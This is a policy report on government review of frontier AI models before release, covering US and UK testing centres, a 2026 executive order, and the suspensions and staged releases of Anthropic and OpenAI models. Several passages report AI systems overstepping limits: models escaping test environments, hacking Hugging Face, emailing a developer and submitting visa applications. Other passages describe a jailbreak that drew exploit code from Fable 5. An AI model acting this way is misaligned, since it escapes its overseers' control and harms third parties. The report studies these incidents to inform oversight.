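# Government Review of AI Models Before Release: The Case For, the Case Against, and the Costs

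## What pre-release review is and the forms it can take

Pre-release review is any examination of an AI model by or for a government before the developer makes the model available to the public. In its lightest form, the developer tells an agency that a new model is coming. The strictest form, called approval or licensing, bars the developer from releasing the model until the agency agrees. Up to early 2026, most review in the United States and Britain was closer to the lightest form. Developers agreed to lend unreleased models to small government testing centres, then made their own decisions about release. People who argue about "testing AI before release" often mean quite different arrangements, and a strong objection to licensing may be a weak one to a notification requirement.

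### Models, products and weights

A model is the trained core of an AI system. For a chatbot, it is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer produces by training on huge quantities of text and other data. A product is what the developer or a customer builds around the model: the app, the instructions the model receives before the user types anything, the filters that block some requests, the account and age checks, and the connections to a web browser or a company's files. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built on the GPT models, and a single model can run inside thousands of products.

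Tests of a model are weak evidence about the products built on it, and vice versa. The US Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI models, known for most of 2026 as CAISI, within its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) reports that when the centre looks for national security risks, developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to learn what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, but it provides little evidence about what a fifteen-year-old will encounter in an app. A good result also doesn't make everything built on the model secure. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quoted the software security specialist Rob van der Veer, who favours vetting models but urged builders to "design the system as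 if the model can still fail."

Whether a model can be withdrawn after release depends on how the developer releases it. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. It can also release the model to selected users first and to the public later. Governments can order a developer to restrict access to a hosted model, and such an order can work because the developer still holds the model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

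Once a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download, copy and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw or change those copies. People with modest skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Review before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, but it is hard to arrange because many of the leading ones come from Chinese companies that have no duty to show them to the US government first. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the assessment that NIST lists for it came after the release.

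The distinction between hosted and open models is not firm, because thieves could steal a hosted model and release it. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company at the time met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal staff. Withdrawing a hosted model also does not undo what users have already done with it.

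### From notice to approval

Five forms of review cover most of what governments have tried or proposed. They differ in who has to act, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the government does nothing.

| Form | Who acts | Who bears the burden of proof | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer tells the government about a model, or about plans to train one | Nobody; the developer owes information only | The developer releases |
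| Voluntary access | The developer lends the model and government staff test it | The government, which can only persuade | The developer releases |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | The developer must submit the model or run required tests | The government, if it wants to go further under some other law | The developer releases once it has met the testing duty |
| Power to suspend | The government orders the developer to hold back or withdraw a model | The government, which must justify its order | The model comes out, or stays out |
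| Approval (licensing) | The developer applies and the government decides | The developer, which must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased, unless the law treats silence as consent after a deadline |

Notice mainly protects governments against surprise. Belfield observed that, until recently, governments learned about a new leading model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them in advance. Notice can come well before release. The first step in Belfield's scheme is for companies to report large training runs before starting them.

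Under voluntary review, developers choose to give testers access to a model, and the British version shows how little authority this requires. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described a body that was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ministers hoped it would lead to better-informed choices and give early warning of the worst risks. The obvious weakness is that a developer with something to fear can decline to take part. Under the June 2026 executive order, American developers may give the government 30 days of access to a new model, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the government's coverage will have a gap if major developers decline.

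Compulsory testing closes that gap but leaves the release decision with the developer. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among the bills that would mandate evaluation before deployment. Without a government veto, a bad result has consequences only if the developer takes it seriously, the public learns of it, or another law gives an official grounds to act. Even so, a required test can delay release as surely as a refusal would if only one agency can run it and that agency is short of staff.

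Suspension and approval can both keep a model off the market, and people often conflate them in debate. They differ in what happens when a government is inattentive or overstretched: it lets a dangerous model through if it has to act to suspend a release, but holds a harmless one back if the release needs its approval. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about which of these errors would be more common and which would be more harmful. For open-weight models, the power to suspend is useful only before release.

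Approval of AI models is usually compared to approval of medicines. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying a process in which developers would release models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug," as Goldman reported. In Belfield's version, which he calls release gate regulation, a regulator with doubts could require further tests, stronger safeguards or additional training rather than simply approving or rejecting the model. He also considers requiring approval for the training run itself, as with rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. This would let the government intervene before a dangerous model exists, but it would have to decide without being able to test the model.

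### Which models, which harms, whose tests

A plan to "test frontier models" (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) leaves its scope open in several ways. Two people can agree on the form of review but have very different systems in mind.

Many proposals use computing power to decide which models to review, usually setting the threshold at 10^26 operations, the total number of calculations used in training. Developers can count operations in advance, so they know whether a model will reach the threshold. Belfield concedes that ability would be a more direct measure, but notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or releasing it. In 2024 he expected a computing threshold to affect only a few companies, once or twice a year. He also made clear that his scheme assumes more computing power would keep driving progress. When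 developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

The threshold could also be based on company revenue. California's frontier AI law of 2025 placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold spares start-ups and university groups, but it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on measured ability tracks the danger most closely, and the June 2026 order uses one that relies on a classified test of hacking skill. This approach is somewhat circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Outsiders also cannot check where a classified threshold is set.

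Reviews also differ in the harms they cover. The British institute's founding paper listed four areas: help for malicious users, such as hackers and weapon-makers; effects on society, including psychological harm, manipulation and bias; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist intervention. The American centre has a narrower brief. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits it to concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." A model could do well on the American tests without anyone checking how it talks to a distressed teenager or how it will affect a trade. People who support review to protect children or jobs therefore want different tests from those the centre runs.

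Finally, reviews differ in who does the testing. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on machine-learning security, told Goldman he worried that "the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house." The British government argued that it should do the testing itself because outsiders could not verify companies' own results, and because tests bearing on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The need for secret knowledge is also a reason to involve the intelligence services. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, while the National Security Agency leads the classified benchmark under the June 2026 order. Private auditors could also do the testing, and sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, want the government to license them.

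### What governments can do instead

Review happens before release. The main alternatives leave the release date to the developer and act at some other point.

Under a disclosure rule, the developer publishes its safety plans or test results, and customers, researchers and journalists judge them. Review does not guarantee disclosure. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, so officials could learn a great deal about a model without the public learning anything. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on certain systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

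Liability applies after harm occurs. Under a duty of care, a developer must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a court or regulator later decides whether it did. The developer doesn't need permission to release a model, and the person who claims an injury normally has to prove it. This can work well where injuries are traceable and small enough for a company to pay for. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, or an attack that nobody can trace to a particular model.

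Rules on particular uses apply to the hospital, lender or employer, whichever model it buys. For example, regulators can require a doctor to confirm any diagnosis from a chatbot without having to predict what the next model will be able to do. But such rules don't stop a criminal who is already breaking the law by writing malicious software.

Governments can combine these tools, as they do with cars. American regulators crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards, as ABC News describes. But carmakers certify their own compliance and can sell a new model without waiting for approval, though they face recalls and lawsuits if it turns out not to comply. Regulating AI "like cars" would therefore mean a much lighter check before release than regulating it like drugs.

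### The record up to early 2026

President Joe Biden created the first American duty to report in an executive order of October 30, 2023. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives presidents powers over industry for the national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, about who held the model weights and how they protected them, and about the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Until the government set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

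This was notice with test results attached. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar," but the order set no such bar. Companies had agreed on categories of test but had no common standard. While NIST was still writing its guidance, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on the listed dangers, so on a plain reading a company that had run none had nothing to report.

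After a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a standing reporting rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Four months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, Donald Trump revoked the order behind the proposal. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). CIO Dive reported that Trump called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and hostile to innovation.

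The testing centres continued after the order ended. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before deployment. It later ran several joint exercises with its American counterpart. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and told the UK Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed." The institute now reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It remains a research body inside government with no power over release.

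The American centre began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, also inside NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the Department of Commerce's announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The centre's name changed again after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October 12 Reuters was calling it CAISSI in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The opening line of its mission is the same as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

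The centre kept testing models through its changes of name. Goldman reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released to the public. Its budget was about $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The companies consented to the testing, and at the start of 2026 no federal rule required an American developer to show a new model to anyone before releasing it.

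## How the United States began reviewing models in 2026

Within six months the federal government was influencing when American companies released their leading models, though there was still no such rule. The change began when one company decided to hold a model back.

### Mythos Preview and the May testing agreements

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because of the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had reached five million times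 without catching the problem. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked the model to try to break out of a sealed computing environment. The model succeeded and then emailed one of its developers.

Anthropic first gave the model to defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. They included eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected others to reach the same level of skill before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. It hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic was also discussing the model with US officials, but it presented the decision to withhold the model as its own.

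Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, which has influenced how critics interpret much of what followed.

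On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, its testing centre, evaluate their models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements covered evaluation and research, not permission to release. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced a former Anthropic employee who left after four days, reportedly under pressure.

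There were already reports that the White House was considering stronger measures, including clearing new models before release. That month, Kevin Hassett compared the process under study to drug approval. The order Trump eventually signed was much milder.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security in the Oval Office on May 21, with technology executives present. He cancelled because he disliked the text, and told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead." According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, officials had been fighting for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

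He signed an order on June 2 without a ceremony. It was not immediately clear how much the text had changed, though O'Brien reported that its 30-day review period was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

Section 3 of the order covers review; the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section gave three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury; the Defense Department, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI did much of the testing that summer.

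Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning in practice their ability to hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is a little loose, but it seems to let the NSA director both choose the threshold and decide on each model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little.

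The benchmark measures only hacking ability. It does not cover harm to children, job losses, or help with biological weapons.

Clause (b) lets a willing developer ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can then jointly choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help to obtain such tools.

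The 30 days in the order come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many press accounts, including O'Brien's, instead describe them as a period before public release, as does Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order envisages that the government gets the model first, then selected partners, and then the public, and it sets no length for the partner stage. A developer that used the full 30 days and then kept the model with partners for two weeks would release it to the public about six weeks after first handing it over. Not all of that would be delay, because developers run their own tests in the same weeks. But estimates of the order's burden that assume a one-month limit before public release are based on a misreading.

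The order also has no clause on what the developer or the government should do if the tests produce an alarming result. It sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum.

Clause (c), the disclaimer, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give to departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

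President Biden's 2023 order required developers to submit reports but did not encourage them to share the models themselves with the government before selling them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out. President Trump's new order asked developers to share their models but allowed them to refuse.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

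On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to only a few Project Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the release, US officials, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

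At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Those rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

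Under the directive, Americans could still use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone's access three days after Fable 5 became public.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. When the company repeated the exercise with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic also reported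 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

Most of what the public knows about the Amazon finding comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling it minor. Still, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence, because withdrawing a new model protects very little if anyone can get the same help from an older one. But the comparison covers only the examples in the report, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could get from a much more skilled model.

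Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible at present. It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to establish it by statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

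On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. During the withdrawal, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the withdrawal led to a modest improvement in safeguards that government testers already rated highly.

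Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft's four criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and the Commerce Department had acted without one on June 12.

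As defined earlier, this was a suspension after release rather than pre-release review. It still affected later releases, because every developer now knew the department could take a model off the market with a letter that took effect the same evening.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model to the administration since before the Anthropic directive. By June 25, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners while the administration built its testing framework. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

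Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on June 24. Accounts of the call come from unnamed sources and differ in tone. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* describes a warning not to release it without their approval. Neither account fits easily with a purely voluntary process.

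The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more softly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company agreed because this seemed the surest route to a broad release within weeks, and says that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI rated the model below "Critical", the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

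Altman was blunter on social media, where he wrote that OpenAI had planned an open-access launch for that day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the post. The post matters for counting the delay because companies often stage releases for their own reasons, but OpenAI had meant to launch to everyone and changed its plan because the government asked.

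CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, and the model went on general release on July 9. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release rested entirely with the companies.

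The official was right about the June order, which had no clause requiring OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI waited at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's model off the market. A developer in that position has good reason to treat a request as an instruction, so we can't judge how free OpenAI was to refuse from the order's terms alone.

### How long the delays lasted

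Press accounts differ on how long the Fable 5 episode lasted. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounded it down to two weeks, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout* put it at three. The figures below are counted from the companies' own dates.

| Model | What held it back | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class model for the general public | Anthropic's own decision | April 7 (Mythos Preview announced) to June 9 (Fable 5 released) | 63 |
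| Mythos 5, for selected US organisations | Export-control directive | June 12 to June 26 | 14 |
| Fable 5, for all users | Export-control directive | June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, for the general public | Government request | June 26 to July 9 | 13 |

The export controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after they ended. The longest wait in the table was Anthropic's own choice, and Mythos Preview itself never became generally available.

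These figures measure how long users waited, not how long officials spent on review. The government had been looking at GPT-5.6 before June 26 and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before June 9. No one has reported that this earlier work delayed either launch. The delays came afterwards, when officials wanted more testing or reacted to a new finding. They also came before the framework in the June order existed, so they are weak evidence of how long reviews under it take.

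The type of delay matters as well as its length. Customers who had never had GPT-5.6 kept using their existing tools, while those who had started to build on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening without notice.

### The August framework and the autumn releases

The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to discuss it. Forlini reported that the companies were reviewing a current draft and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The White House chose not to publish the framework.

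By then a third large developer, Google, had also shown the government a model early. It announced on July 21 that it had made 3.5 Flash Cyber available to officials before release. Public concern was also growing because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three incidents of its own. The developers' own models had broken in, whereas the June order was designed mainly to address outside attackers.

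The next major release, GPT-6 Astra, went differently from GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it broadly on September 3, although it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse, stricter isolation of the model during development and wider monitoring of its behaviour. It mentions no government hold and no preview limited to approved partners.

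A model that OpenAI rated below Critical was released in July after a 13-day delay, yet a more dangerous one came out in September with no announced delay. Officials may have tested Astra privately and been satisfied with its safeguards, or they may have become less willing to intervene. The framework is secret and the company did not describe any review, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether the framework was used at all.

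The same uncertainty applies to Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which also came out in the autumn. Neither the government nor the developers appear to have announced a delay to either model. The absence of a public dispute is some evidence against a hold on the scale of June's, but not against a review of the models.

Meanwhile, Anthropic made the restricted release of its strongest hacking tools a standing arrangement. On October 6 it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals could apply to use models including Mythos 5.1 with fewer of their requests blocked. Project Glasswing's existing members moved into one of the three levels. The customer application process described in the company's announcement does not involve the government.

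### Jay Clayton's task force

In late September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord on AI. He has called the accord "morally binding". On October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies.

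The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It therefore cannot itself require a developer to submit a model, though its members run agencies with their own legal powers. One of its jobs is to carry out the accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write and enforce its own safety and security standards.

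At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members also agreed to commission a risk report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". This is broader than the June order's benchmark but still leaves out children and jobs.

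So far the task force has done more about incidents than about releases. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late reports. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to the White House, participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

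## The security case for review

The security case for review is about preventing mass harm. Someone might use a model to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or the model itself might act against its developer's wishes in a way the developer cannot stop. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, concedes that such catastrophes are still theoretical, though models' hacking abilities are already real. Because supporters can't point to a catastrophe that review would have prevented, they argue that developers have predictable reasons to release models they should hold back.

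### Reasons not to leave release to developers alone

Most product-safety rules protect customers, but when a hacker uses an AI model, the customer is the attacker and the victims may never have used the product. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that could have let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. This would have put the bank's customers at risk whether or not they had ever used Claude. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation, calls this a market failure because developers and users get most of the benefits when a model succeeds, while whole populations bear the damage when it fails.

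Some of the harm would also be irreversible. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for children's throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered every remaining gallon. An open-weight model would be even harder to recall. Salvador retells the story of the medicine because Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale.

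*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) observes that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. It argues that this may be too late for an AI system more intelligent than people, because society may not recover from the first disaster. If society could recover, regulating afterward would be painful but workable, and the case for permanently requiring review before release would be much weaker. The risk of irreversible harm is also the best argument for letting the government block a release, because a government that can only test models could not prevent the harm.

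Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company had published large totals of software flaws but withheld the details behind them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials will act on the information that happens to reach them and miss what developers conceal. They add that a company that finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model may hesitate to tell a government that tends to respond with bans.

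The withdrawal of Fable 5 fits their description, because it followed a tip from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey leading developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only inside the company. This remedy stops well short of requiring government approval. The information argument supports this kind of access, but it does not show that officials should also decide whether a model is released.

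Competition gives even careful developers a reason to hurry. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. The median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026, according to a tracker cited in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

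Developers sometimes hold back a model despite competition. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks without being ordered to. But one company's restraint does not bind its rivals. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A rule that covers every developer removes the advantage of releasing first, and it need not be a licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein point to another part of the Defense Production Act, section 708, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use such an agreement to commit not to release models with certain abilities.

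The British government argues that it should do its own tests because some of them need secret knowledge, and this argument is strongest for weapons. A tester judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon has to know what a correct answer looks like and what hostile groups can already do, and much of that is secret. Sexton wants evaluators to consult the intelligence agencies for this reason, and notes that private auditors would find it harder than a government agency to get classified information. The need for secret knowledge is a strong reason for the state to run some of the tests, but a weaker one for letting the same officials set release dates. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who favour some government review, caution that national security agencies lean towards secrecy and central control.

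### Models that escape their developer's control

The Hugging Face break-in, carried out by unreleased OpenAI models, gave a concrete example to supporters of review who fear a loss of control. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that opposes mandatory review, reports that the models escaped their test environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation in which their refusals of hacking requests had been reduced. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published *AI models are escaping their cages*, which called on Trump and Congress to pass federal rules on oversight and accountability.

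The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of a model during testing, but it does little to support a check at release, which would have come too late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue more generally that a focus on release misses some of the most serious future risks, because those may come from models that companies use internally. A check at release could also come too late to prevent theft, since a foreign state could steal the weights as soon as training ends and would then have the model without paying to train it.

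Anyone who wants review mainly for these reasons should therefore want it to start earlier. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer would need authorisation before training began, with agreed security measures and estimates of how the model's abilities would grow. Belfield suggests testing models during and after training, and asking developers for a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already have to provide safety cases. Both schemes would intrude much further into a company's work than a 30-day review of a finished model.

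### A head start for defenders

Review could also give defenders access to a model before attackers, which would be useful whether or not the model is too dangerous to release. Both groups can use a tool that finds flaws in software. If software makers use the model first and fix what it finds, attackers who get it later will find fewer ways in. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access, where developers shape access to AI with advanced hacking skills to favour defenders. In one of its scenarios, a developer gives an AI agent that finds flaws to vetted security researchers and open-source programmers before releasing it more broadly.

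This argument supports a delay rather than a veto because the benefit is temporary. Once users have installed a fix, withholding the model no longer protects them from that flaw. The delay also loses most of its value when a rival releases an equally capable model. Someone certain that a model should go public could still want defenders to have it a few weeks earlier.

A useful delay for the first model at a new level of hacking skill is probably between several weeks and several months. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the update. By industry convention, people who find flaws wait 90 days before publishing them. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, less than the average time to produce one patch. Anthropic's estimate that rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months sets an upper limit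 on the delay. Later models at the same level should need less time, because defenders already have a comparable tool.

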